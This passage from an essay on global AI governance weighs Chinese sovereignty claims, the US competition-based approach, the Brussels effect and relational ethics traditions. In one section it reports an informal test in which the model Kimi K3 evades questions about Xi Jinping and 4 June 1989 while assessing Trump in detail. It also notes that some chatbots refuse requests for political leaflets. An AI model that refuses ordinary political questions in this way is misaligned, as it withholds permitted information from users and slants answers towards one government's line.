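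The link to Confucius is real, but the idea concerns people rather than states. Chenyang Li, a philosopher who writes on Confucian harmony, draws on a passage in the *Zuo Zhuan*, an early chronicle, in which the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup. A cook needs different ingredients, and nobody would eat water flavoured with water. Similarly, a good minister points out what is wrong with a ruler's plan, while one who repeats whatever the ruler says adds nothing. It is reasonable to extend this analogy to relations between states, but the original passage is about criticising one's own ruler, so it supports the user in Shenzhen who wants the leaflet.

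Scholars disagree more sharply about *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", which some of them see behind the idea of a shared future. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang has argued since 2005 that it offers a model of world order that excludes nobody. William Callahan replied in 2008 that it would replace Western dominance with a Chinese hierarchy. The historian Ge Zhaoguang objects that *tianxia* in practice ranked the Chinese above the "barbarians" around them, so the egalitarian version is a modern invention. Even if Zhao is right, *tianxia* is poor support for sovereignty, because he argues that a world divided into sovereign states cannot look after its common interests.

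Sovereign equality entered Chinese policy through European international law and the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China agreed with India in 1954. This history does not make the Chinese position insincere, but officials who dismiss human rights as Western would have to explain why sovereignty's European origin does not count against it.

### Governments that do not share their people's morals

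Sovereignty protects whoever governs, and the principle of non-interference applies in full whether or not the government shares the moral views of most of its people. When the Chinese government tells other countries to respect China's choice about political leaflets, it is asking them to respect a choice that the government made and that the user in Shenzhen could not vote on.

The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) worries that WAICO could spread this arrangement. It cites a July 2026 report that found that China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from the Party's approved narratives as a security risk. If safety standards treat criticism of the government as a safety problem, an organisation that harmonises them might spread a political norm along with the technical ones. There is no sign that WAICO has done so, and its members could refuse, but the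 worry can be checked once WAICO starts to publish standards.

The main reply comes from colonial history. From the 1840s until 1943, treaties exempted British and American citizens in China from Chinese courts, partly on the grounds that Chinese law fell short of civilised standards. A British merchant accused of cheating a customer in Shanghai faced a British judge. The powers that set the rules for claiming African territory in Berlin in 1885 promised to care for Africans' "moral and material well-being", but no African government took part. A country with this kind of past has good reason to distrust a moral code for AI offered by richer states, especially if those states' companies would profit from it. Non-interference is a crude protection, but a weak state can invoke it without first proving that its own laws are good.

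The history of colonialism is a strong argument against letting a few powerful countries enforce their norms on everyone else, but a much weaker one against human rights, because opponents of empire relied on those too. The 29 Asian and African governments that met at Bandung in 1955, including China's, listed respect for fundamental human rights first among their ten principles and respect for sovereignty second. Colonialism was wrong because it took self-government away from peoples, and a home-grown government that will not let its people criticise it cannot easily claim to have fully restored self-government.

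### Harm that crosses a border

Sovereignty gives less guidance when one country's AI harms another, since both states can appeal to it. It still gives some, because international law has long barred states from knowingly letting their territory become a source of serious damage to others. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State.

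Everyone in that case agreed that ruined crops were a harm, but countries may disagree about what counts as a harm from AI. In a small, informal test, HRIC asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, to assess Xi Jinping and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The model avoided both questions and suggested changing the subject, but it assessed Donald Trump in detail. If schools in another country adopted such a model, that country's opposition might call it interference in their politics, which the Initiative forbids. The provider could answer that the country had freely chosen the product, as digital sovereignty entitles it to do. Deciding between them would require a further norm about what children should be able to learn from a chatbot.

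Open-source release makes the problem harder. Under the Initiative, suppliers should obey local law wherever they provide AI, but AI should also be available on open-source terms. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't block leaflets in one country and allow them in another. The developer also can't recall the model if criminals abroad use it to hack into hospitals.

The Chinese government accepts that some risks need common rules. Its position paper proposes banning cyberattacks on other countries' critical infrastructure and setting up a global system for testing the risks of large models. But states would have to agree on the tests, and if they decide by consensus, the country whose companies create the risk can block an agreement. WAICO's two-thirds vote avoids this problem among its members, but it cannot bind the United States, which has not joined.

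### Unequal access

Defenders of sovereignty also reply that if states don't choose their own norms, somebody else usually chooses for them. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a comment in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, makes the same complaint about representation.

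Access to the technology is just as uneven, and it can end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US administration moved to bar non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company suspended access worldwide. Tao and Sun (2026) cite a Reuters report of this in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*. They write for the *Global Times*, another state newspaper, and are hardly neutral, but the example is a good one. A foreign hospital that relied on those models would have lost them because of a decision by a government in which its patients had no voice.

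It is less clear that the Chinese programme would change this much. In July 2026 China offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and promised an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. Spread evenly across the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, the courses would train seven or eight people per country each year. Under a separate plan, China promises better access to data and computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Sytnik observes that most states take part in discussing the rules while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. Sytnik leaves open whether WAICO will give the Global South technological power to match its numbers or simply enlarge China's sphere of influence.

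Open models offer some protection against that. A country that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it even if Beijing later objects, but it can't do the same with an American model that runs only on its owner's servers. The country can also retrain the downloaded model to answer questions that the developer trained it to avoid. But running and retraining a model both require chips and engineers, and the countries that most need this protection have the fewest of them.

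## The view that norms should spread by competition, without a global rule

People who favour competition agree with the Chinese government that each country should write its own AI rules, but they do not want the UN to add common ones. They want governments and companies to try different norms and copy the ones that work. The US government is the most powerful defender of this position, although its conduct since 2025 only partly fits the argument.

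### Why do without a world body

The main fear is that governments that censor would gain control of a world body with power over AI, since they would make up many of the members it answers to. If the body had to define harmful content, a majority could vote to treat leaflets against heads of government as a threat to public order, and the chatbot in Houston would have to refuse requests for them too.

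The UN Convention against Cybercrime shows that a government that censors can start a global rule and see it adopted. Russia first proposed the convention, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. It commits states to help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups warned that governments that punish criticism with sentences that long could ask other states for evidence against their critics. States can refuse such requests, which limits the danger.

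Russia has the opposite fear. According to a United Nations transcript, its representative asked at the Security Council in September 2025 who would decide what counts as responsible use of AI, and predicted that a small group of countries would exclude the rest. If each side expects the other to control a world body, neither will want to give it much power.

Rules made early may also be wrong. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act included no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later. Legislators could add them because the law was still a draft, but amending a treaty with 190 parties would take much longer.

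Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, compares AI to nuclear power, whose promise the world left unrealised for decades. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, also argued that focusing on speculative risks entrenches the companies that already lead. That is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a small one.

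The more constructive argument is that rival systems produce evidence about how different rules work. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that one US state could serve as a laboratory without risk to the others. China makes providers pay for a chatbot's false accusations only if they were at fault. If another country made them pay regardless of fault, a few years of court records could show whether the stricter rule leads to fewer false accusations and whether it drives small providers out of business. A single worldwide rule would prevent this comparison.

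This works better in the shopkeeper case than in the leaflet case. People who disagree about liability mostly want fewer false accusations at a tolerable cost, so they can find the same figures persuasive. But an official who thinks a refused leaflet is a success and a user who thinks it is a failure can't settle their disagreement by counting refusals.

### The American position since 2025

Vice President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's position at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, The Journal reported. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, according to the Associated Press (2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", which means letting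 companies release products without first asking a regulator for permission.

That September, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. No other country pushed back in this way during that week's UN meetings, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and he seemed sceptical even of voluntary agreements. In Delhi the following February, he said that AI governance "must be local" and that the United States did not want to impose global standards.

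The administration's written plans are more ambitious than that. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order issued in July, aims to have American "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released the same day, accuses international bodies of promoting "cultural agendas that do not align with American values" and of yielding to Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition. It calls on US diplomats to use those bodies to promote rules that reflect American values. It also recommends tariffs, among other tools, against allies that undercut US export controls.

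Vance had already said in Paris that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, as CBS News reported. But a country that regulates those companies more strictly is running the kind of experiment that competition is supposed to encourage. The objection makes more sense if the administration wants American norms to prevail.

Its main tool is the American AI Exports Program, which the July 2025 order created. Groups of companies assemble a complete package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies get priority access to federal loans, guarantees and insurance. According to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), they can also get faster reviews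 of their export licences, and the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and the department had picked 33 groups by November 2026, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). It is unclear how much the programme adds to ordinary trade. Winter-Levy and Tawil warn in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

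### What changed by late 2026

The administration still rejects global governance, but it is now more willing to sign non-binding texts and form its own groups. In February 2026 it endorsed the Delhi Declaration, along with about 90 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU. Brookings, in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), saw this as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation. The endorsement is weak evidence of a change of mind, because the Declaration is mainly about spreading AI's benefits, which the administration already wanted.

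In June, 35 countries signed an American-backed statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and mineral supply chains. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also describes an executive order from that month, under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. In July, the United States sent a White House senior adviser to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all UN members in Geneva.

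The pressure grew in September, when several American AI industry leaders called for a coordinated slowdown. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The same week, Kratsios told the Security Council that there was no case for a pause and that countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Agency, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's stance even with Xi Jinping's. The administration has nonetheless begun talks with China about AI risks.

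The US government has also kept control over who can buy American technology. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 restricts AI chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). There may be good security reasons for this, but it limits the competition to buyers the government approves.

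### The Brussels effect and its conditions

Norms can spread without a treaty through regulatory export, in which one jurisdiction's rules reach other countries through its market or technology. The best-known example is the "Brussels effect", which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named in 2012 and developed in a 2020 book. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make several versions of its product. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. Once the company has paid to comply, it has a reason to ask its own government to impose the same costs on its domestic rivals. The de jure effect occurs when the government agrees.

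Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect. The EU AI Act, which sets duties based on a system's risk, meets some of them much better than others.

The market must be large enough that companies would lose more by leaving it than by complying with its rules. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and American companies depend heavily on foreign customers. Kratsios said in Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States.

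**Regulatory capacity.** A regulator needs the expertise to write and enforce its rules, and penalties that companies fear. Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. But many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities to enforce it, and the technical standards companies need to comply were also late.

**Strict rules.** The jurisdiction must be willing to set stricter rules than others, since a company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the rest. This condition has weakened most. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the Act, and by summer 2026 the EU had deferred the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. The Act's transparency rules still took effect in August 2026 as planned.

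**Inelastic targets.** The people or things being regulated must not be able to escape the rule by moving. Investors can shift their money to avoid a financial rule, but the chatbot's users in Paris will not move abroad to get a better one, and the Act still covers its provider even if the company moves its headquarters to Houston. The provider can still withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

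**Indivisibility.** Treating each market differently must be hard or expensive. A provider trains its model once for the whole world, so rules on training data or on testing the model are likely to affect its product everywhere. By contrast, a notice that users are talking to a machine is easy to turn on in Paris and off in Houston. The Act's duties for specific uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, fall in between, because suppliers often already adapt such products to each customer.

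### Who has followed the EU

Companies' behavior offers some support for the de facto effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. But some signatories had published their own safety policies before the code existed, so it is hard to know how much the EU changed their behavior.

Legislatures outside the EU have adopted its risk-based approach unevenly. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does on high-risk ones, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. Vietnam passed a law with tiers of risk in December 2025. Brazil's Senate had approved a similar bill a year earlier, but the lower house did not vote on it in 2025. Japan chose a law without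 penalties, and Canada's bill on high-impact systems died in Parliament in January 2025. Texas also started with a bill on high-risk systems but passed the much narrower law that requires proof of intent to discriminate.

So far, other governments have copied the EU's idea of sorting AI systems by risk more readily than its penalties. This doesn't prove a Brussels effect, since a legislature can copy a law because it likes it, without any pressure from companies. That would still count as norms spreading by competition. The EU's delay gives other governments a reason to wait, because they cannot yet see how the high-risk rules work in practice.

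### Chinese models as a second route

Cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, spread norms when other countries adopt them. Those countries also receive the developers' choices about training data and which questions to refuse, which were made under Chinese law. If the models are good and cheap enough for people to want them, the Chinese government doesn't need a large import market or a regulator that foreign companies fear.

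Singapore's national AI programme, for example, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. It had previously used models from Meta and Google. Singapore at least has the engineers to retrain such a model. Huawei also sells governments an "AI in a Box", and Chinese companies often combine such packages with financing and with training that promotes Chinese approaches to governing technology, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*.

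A parliament that copies a law can debate and change the text, but nobody votes on the defaults in a downloaded model. The engineer who chose the model for its price may never have checked how it handles requests for political leaflets. Kratsios promises that American models come without "embedded political orthodoxies", but they also refused some of these requests in the Oversight Board's test. A buyer therefore has reason to test American models too.

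### Market power

Critics object that competition spreads the strongest seller's norms, whether or not they are the best. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. At the Security Council in 2025, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies.

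Competition also rewards providers for pleasing their customers, and the shopkeeper is not one of them. The shopkeeper may never have used the chatbot that invented the conviction, so the provider can neglect the problem without losing a customer.

Buyers also cannot always switch suppliers later. In Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, Kratsios draws a lesson from Huawei's success in 5G mobile networks, where many countries found the equipment too cumbersome to replace even after warnings about security. That gives exporters a reason to enter a market before their rivals, but it also gives everyone else a reason to doubt that they could later drop a supplier whose norms suit them badly.

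Defenders can reply that a choice between two suppliers is better than one rule with no alternative, and that rivalry gives buyers some bargaining power. In Delhi, for instance, Kratsios offered to include partner countries' own AI companies in the American export packages. This reply is reasonable for India, with its huge market and its engineers, but Somalia has much less to bargain with. The American offer became less convincing in June 2026, when foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's best models.

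### Harm that competition cannot price

The argument from experiments assumes that each country bears the results of its own rules. Suppose two countries each have a company that could release a dangerous model. Testing its own company's model would cost each country $6 billion and prevent $10 billion of damage, half of it at home and half in the other country. A country that requires the test alone spends $6 billion to save itself $5 billion, and loses $1 billion. If both require it, each spends $6 billion and avoids $10 billion of damage, a gain of $4 billion. Watching what works elsewhere won't help, because any country that tries the test alone will find that it costs more than it saves at home.

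Axios (2025) raised a related worry that the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with AI disasters. Other countries could still agree among themselves, but their agreement would not cover most of the leading developers.

Defenders have two good replies. First, so many of those developers are American that US law could protect much of the world without a treaty. Second, where several countries are involved, a small group can act faster than 193 governments and leave out those that would use safety rules to censor. Both replies depend on what the United States does. Its June 2026 order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and Pax Silica is about supply chains and growth, not dangerous models.

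Even a system of competing national rules needs some cooperation, because governments can't tell which rules to copy if countries keep their AI failures secret. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks.

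## The view that liberal ethics is too narrow a base

A country that copies another country's AI rules also adopts the assumptions about people behind them. Most AI guidelines are written for an individual who owns some data, agrees or refuses to share it, and complains when a company breaks the agreement. Some philosophers think this leaves out much of what matters morally, such as what children owe their parents, or what a company owes a community whose language it records. They want a global rule to draw partly on relational ethics, the moral theories that start from a person's ties and roles. Translating a consent form into Chinese or Swahili would not satisfy them, because each person would still have to decide alone.

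Suppose a woman of 82 lives alone and has fallen twice. Her son lives in another city and wants to install an AI camera that detects falls, learns her daily routine and lets him watch live video. She is frail but can still make her own decisions. A liberal would mainly ask whether she consents. A relational ethicist would also ask what the son owes her, how the camera would change the way they treat each other, and who else it would film.

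### Humaneness, ritual and roles

*Ren*, the idea that P. C. Chang wanted in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is the central virtue of the *Analects*. It can mean caring for others or, more broadly, moral excellence as a whole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics*. Confucius gives his students different definitions of it, perhaps because they had different faults.

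*Li*, or ritual propriety, covers everything from funerals to the way people greet a neighbour. These customs give people agreed ways to show respect, and practising them makes people more respectful. Confucius was willing to change some customs. He accepted a cheaper silk cap in place of the traditional linen one. But he still bowed to a ruler before climbing the steps to the dais, as people used to, because bowing afterwards took the ruler's permission for granted. His test for a new practice was whether it still expressed the right attitude, and people can apply the same test to a camera or a video call.

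Confucians hold that duties come with roles, and they give particular weight to what children owe their parents. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people think feeding their parents is enough, although they feed their dogs and horses too. He wants children to respect their parents as well. A son who thinks his parents are wrong should gently tell them so. Scholars disagree about whether he must then give in. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, distinguished serving one's parents from obeying them.

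Confucian ethics is therefore less collectivist than many comparisons suggest. *Cultural and Ethical Foundations of AI Governance Divergence* (Cai and Yin, 2025) contrasts a Confucian model of collective welfare and government leadership with a liberal model of individual rights, and recommends integrating them. But Mencius, another early Confucian, praised the legendary king Shun for marrying without telling his father, who would have forbidden it. Obeying would have left Shun bitter towards his parents, which would have harmed the whole family. Like Yan Ying, Mencius and Xunzi expected ministers to tell a ruler when he was wrong. However, neither argued that anyone should protect the minister from an angry ruler, which is the protection a person with a political leaflet needs most.

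### Rights as a fallback

The philosophers Henry Rosemont, Roger Ames and Craig Ihara have doubted that rights belong in Confucian ethics. Ihara gives the example of a ballet dancer who fails to catch a partner. The dancer has done something wrong, but nobody needs the idea of a right to explain why, since the catch was part of the dancer's role. A family that lives by its roles would likewise lose nothing by having no concept of rights.

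Joseph Chan, a political philosopher from Hong Kong, agrees that an ideal community would not depend on rights, but thinks real communities often fall short. He therefore treats rights as a "fallback apparatus" that vulnerable people can use when care and mediation fail. Li (2017), in *Education as a Human Right*, compares this to a story about Confucius, who as minister of justice supposedly established a penal law and never had to use it.

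Chan would keep the list of human rights short and limit it to civil and political rights, such as a fair trial and freedom from torture, partly because courts can enforce these more easily. Li objects that this is a liberal's list. Confucians have always put education among their highest priorities, so in Li's view they should insist on a right to it. The criticism is fair, but the Universal Declaration already includes education, so Li's proposal would change the emphasis of human rights more than their content.

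Justin Tiwald, a scholar of Confucian thought, points out that both camps use the fallback idea. Chan takes it to show that Confucians can accept rights, while Ihara and Ames take it to show how far Confucians are from mainstream liberals. The dispute matters less for AI companies than for families. A mother and son can rely on their relationship before turning to rights, but the shopkeeper whom the chatbot calls a fraudster has no relationship with its provider, and most users have only a thin one. Strangers need the fallback from the start, so Chan's kind of Confucian would want much the same legal rights against providers as a liberal.

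### Ubuntu, Buddhist and Indigenous approaches

Ubuntu is an ethic from southern Africa, often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". The technologist Sabelo Mhlambi applied it to AI in a 2020 paper, *From Rationality to Relationality*. Mhlambi argues that AI developers have relied on a Western view of personhood as rationality, according to the abstract in The Living Library. In the Berkman Klein Center's 2020 summary of the argument, if people become persons through their relationships, the harms of automated decisions are violations of those relationships. For example, a lender's system that marks down everyone from one district wrongs each applicant and also leads lenders to treat the whole community as a risk.

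Mhlambi wants the people a system affects to help shape it, and told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow". *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (Mhlambi and Tiribelli, 2023) keeps the principle of autonomy but redefines it to include the relationships through which people become able to choose.

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in South Africa, defines Ubuntu more precisely. In Metz's theory, people relate well when they share a way of life and help one another for the other's sake. Sharing a way of life means thinking of themselves as "we" and cooperating willingly. People have dignity because they are capable of such relationships, and an act is wrong when it fails to respect that capacity. Metz has argued from this theory that AI systems should not simply maximise total welfare, partly because people owe more to their families than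 to strangers.

The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom defends privacy on Buddhist grounds. Buddhists deny that anyone has a fixed, independent self, so a right to privacy seems to have nobody to protect. He replies that persons are real enough for everyday purposes, and that privacy is worth protecting because it helps them live well together. He traces violations of privacy to greed, hatred and delusion, the three mental states that Buddhists blame for most suffering. He judges an AI system by whether it reduces suffering, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use it. He also expects developers to work on their own character, since a greedy company can follow a rule and still look for ways around it.

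Indigenous writers on AI often start from a community's ties to its land, its ancestors and its future generations. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* of 2020 grew out of two workshops in Honolulu, whose participants did not claim to speak for all Indigenous peoples. It asks developers to design with a particular community, follow its protocols and respect its control over its data. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement an earlier scientific standard, FAIR, which covers how researchers should make data easy to find and reuse but not whose data they are.

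The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, for example, collected about 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers to build speech recognition, and it licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. Individual consent would not give the same protection, because if each speaker could sell recordings separately, a foreign company could buy enough to build a Māori-language product without asking the community.

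### The camera

If the mother refuses the camera, a liberal would accept her decision, because a competent adult may take risks in her own home that her son would not take. Metz's version of Ubuntu also rules out forcing the camera on her, but for a different reason. People cannot share a way of life that one of them has imposed, so forcing it on her would damage the relationship it is meant to serve. On this view, the son should keep talking with her and bring in relatives and neighbours, who might offer to look in more often.

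A Confucian son would also keep trying to persuade her, but he might find grounds to overrule her. Xunzi wrote that a filial son does not follow orders that would put his parents in danger. After a third fall, the son could argue that he serves his mother better by installing the camera openly against her wishes, which a liberal rule would forbid. Buddhist reasoning is less definite. The son would have to weigh her distress at being watched against the risk that she will lie on the floor for hours with a broken hip. Since Hongladarom puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the technology, the son should probably try a wrist alarm first.

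Suppose instead that she agrees, and that the son feels so reassured that he stops visiting. A liberal may think him cold but has no rule against his staying away. A Confucian would say that he has failed in his duty, because checking on a screen that she has eaten is close to the care people give their animals. Someone reasoning from Ubuntu would worry that the neighbours will stop coming too. A Buddhist would ask about the son's state of mind. If he checks the video 20 times a day, the camera may be making him more anxious without helping her much.

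All four traditions give reasons not to hide the camera. A liberal would object that she has not consented. A follower of Ubuntu would say that nobody can cooperate with a person who is deceiving them, and a Buddhist would say that the son is breaking the precept against false speech. A Confucian would call hiding the camera disrespectful. The son could cite Shun, who kept his marriage from his father, but Shun was making a decision about his own life, not spying on his father's. All four would also want to protect a paid carer who works in the home all day. The liberal would treat the carer as another individual with a right to privacy, while the others would start from what the family owes someone it depends on.

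The liberal and relational traditions disagree about the recordings. If the provider offers the mother a discount for letting it train its models on her videos, a liberal would usually let her accept. Mhlambi objects to turning people's digital lives into a commodity, a Buddhist would suspect greed, and a Confucian would say that a son should not let a company profit from his mother's frailty. The relational traditions would therefore support a stricter rule than liberals would.

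Much of this concerns the son, not the provider. Governments can turn family duties into law, and since 2013 Chinese law has required adult children who live apart from their parents to visit often. That July, a court in Wuxi ordered a woman to visit her 77-year-old mother at least once every two months. But family visits do not affect other countries, so a global AI rule can omit them and cover the product, for example by requiring a light that shows when someone is watching. The provider's hardest choice is who controls the off switch, because a liberal would give it to the mother and a follower of Xunzi might give it to the son.

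### The decolonial argument

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, give a different reason to distrust a purely liberal base, one that concerns power more than the content of liberal ethics. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, an AI company. Their central term is "coloniality", the patterns of power that survive after colonial rule ends. Colonial governments took land and labour and decided whose knowledge counted, and many of the economic and intellectual hierarchies remained after independence.

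Mohamed and colleagues argue that AI can reproduce those hierarchies. They compare rich governments and technology companies to "metropoles", the centres of imperial power, and people with less influence over AI to the periphery. The centre gets data and cheap labour from the periphery, tries out products there and writes the standards. Its values then come to look neutral because few people who might question them take part in the discussion.

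Supporters of this view cite the poorly paid workers, often in former colonies, who label training data. They also cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America underrepresented. The same year, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows because they thought it neglected their interests.

In another, weaker example, Mohamed and colleagues write that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weak there, and intended to use them later in the United States and Britain. The dates only partly fit, since Kenya's 2017 election came after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory. But the order of events does not affect the charge that the company took advantage of weaker laws.

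Decolonial thinkers disagree about what should change. Some would replace Western knowledge with local knowledge, some would add to what already exists, and others would examine all research from the position of the people with least power. Only the first approach would require a global rule to give up liberal ethics. Mohamed and colleagues recommend that engineers question their assumptions while they build a system, not only in an assessment afterwards. They also want the centre to learn from the periphery, and communities to have more say over the systems that affect them.

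This argument does not generally support state sovereignty. Mohamed and colleagues criticise the governments of India and Kenya for their digital identity systems, and New Zealand's for using predictive tools on Māori families. They also admit that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can oversimplify it, and that theorists can end up speaking for the people they mean to help.

Their argument is a stronger case for changing who writes the rules than for rejecting liberal norms, because a Kenyan voter whom a foreign company has manipulated can complain in entirely liberal terms that the company ignored the voter's privacy and free choice.

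### What 14 experts meant by privacy, transparency and fairness

If relational ethics affects how people understand AI rules, the same words should mean different things in different places. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences by interviewing 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Bangladesh, Jamaica, New Zealand, France and the United States. They asked each expert to define five common values, among them privacy, transparency and fairness, "based on your cultural context".

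Participants described privacy as something that families and communities negotiate together, considering the group's reputation as well as the individual's wishes. One complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. Participants understood transparency more as having grounds for trust than as receiving technical information. In one example, farmers became uncomfortable about sharing their data after they asked how an AI tool knew whether it would rain and nobody could tell them. Participants saw access as the first requirement of fairness, and one said that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". By that standard, a chatbot that gives equally good answers to everyone who can use it could still be unfair to people without a phone or electricity.

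Oguine and colleagues call the difference between a principle's intended meaning and its local meaning a "translation gap". Participants did not reject the principles themselves, which suggests that a global rule could keep the familiar words if it left people room to interpret them.

The study is too small to show how common these interpretations are. Oguine and colleagues found 62 suitable experts, of whom 14 completed an interview, none of them from China or India. They acknowledge that the answers do not represent whole cultures and may differ from what people do in practice.

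The study also asked people to define privacy for their culture, which invites them to describe a cultural difference. It had only one participant each from France and the United States, too few for a comparison. A French farmer, too, might distrust a forecast that nobody can explain. The clearest statement about collective privacy concerns Māori extended families, but Oguine and colleagues attribute it to a participant listed under Bangladesh. Either the label is wrong or the participant was describing another culture.

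### Idealised traditions and their dissenters

Critics say relational ethicists compare the best version of their own tradition with the worst of liberalism. Confucian families often left the work of caring for parents to daughters-in-law, who had little say. Caste is also a system of duties based on social ties. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, cites xenophobic attacks in South Africa as evidence that Ubuntu has limited influence even in its home region. Yilma also cites research that found Ubuntu played no significant role in the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

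Defenders can point out that liberal states praised freedom while keeping slaves and colonies, so failing to live up to an ideal does not refute it. That is a good reply if they apply it evenly, which means they cannot use the record of Western governments to discredit liberal ethics and then judge Ubuntu or Confucian ethics by its texts alone.

People within these traditions also disagree with one another. The Mohists, early rivals of the Confucians, rejected the idea that people should care more for their families than for strangers. In the 1910s, writers in China's New Culture Movement attacked filial duty for sacrificing the young to the old. Among African philosophers, Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that people achieve personhood through their community, and Kwame Gyekye replied that this view leaves too little room for individual rights. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values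 at risk from artificial intelligence?*, bases human dignity on a conception of personhood and worries that companies' use of AI threatens it. Menkiti and Gyekye might disagree about how much of that conception deserves protection.

A global rule that adopted "the Confucian view" or "the African view" would therefore take sides in arguments that Chinese and African people are still having. It would often favour elders, who tend to have more authority over what counts as tradition. Chan's fallback is useful here too, because a daughter-in-law who does not want to spend her life as an unpaid carer needs rights she can use against her own family.

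Relational ethics also has Western versions. Feminist philosophers in Europe and North America have developed an ethics of care and theories of relational autonomy since the 1980s. Mhlambi and Tiribelli draw on Western moral philosophy as well as Ubuntu.

### From values to requirements

Even engineers who are sympathetic to Ubuntu may not know how to apply it. Yilma argues that its content is unclear, that it gives developers little guidance and that it isn't shared across Africa. Of the five national AI strategies Yilma examined (those of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda), only Benin's came close to Ubuntu. It lists concepts that include peace and solidarity but doesn't explain how to apply them. UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has a clause on living in "interconnected societies", which one of its drafters says was meant to incorporate Ubuntu,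 Buddhism and Taoism, but the clause seems too general for a company to violate.

The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds the same problem in much of the academic literature. Writers describe a harm such as bias and present Ubuntu as the remedy, often without showing how it would change the analysis.

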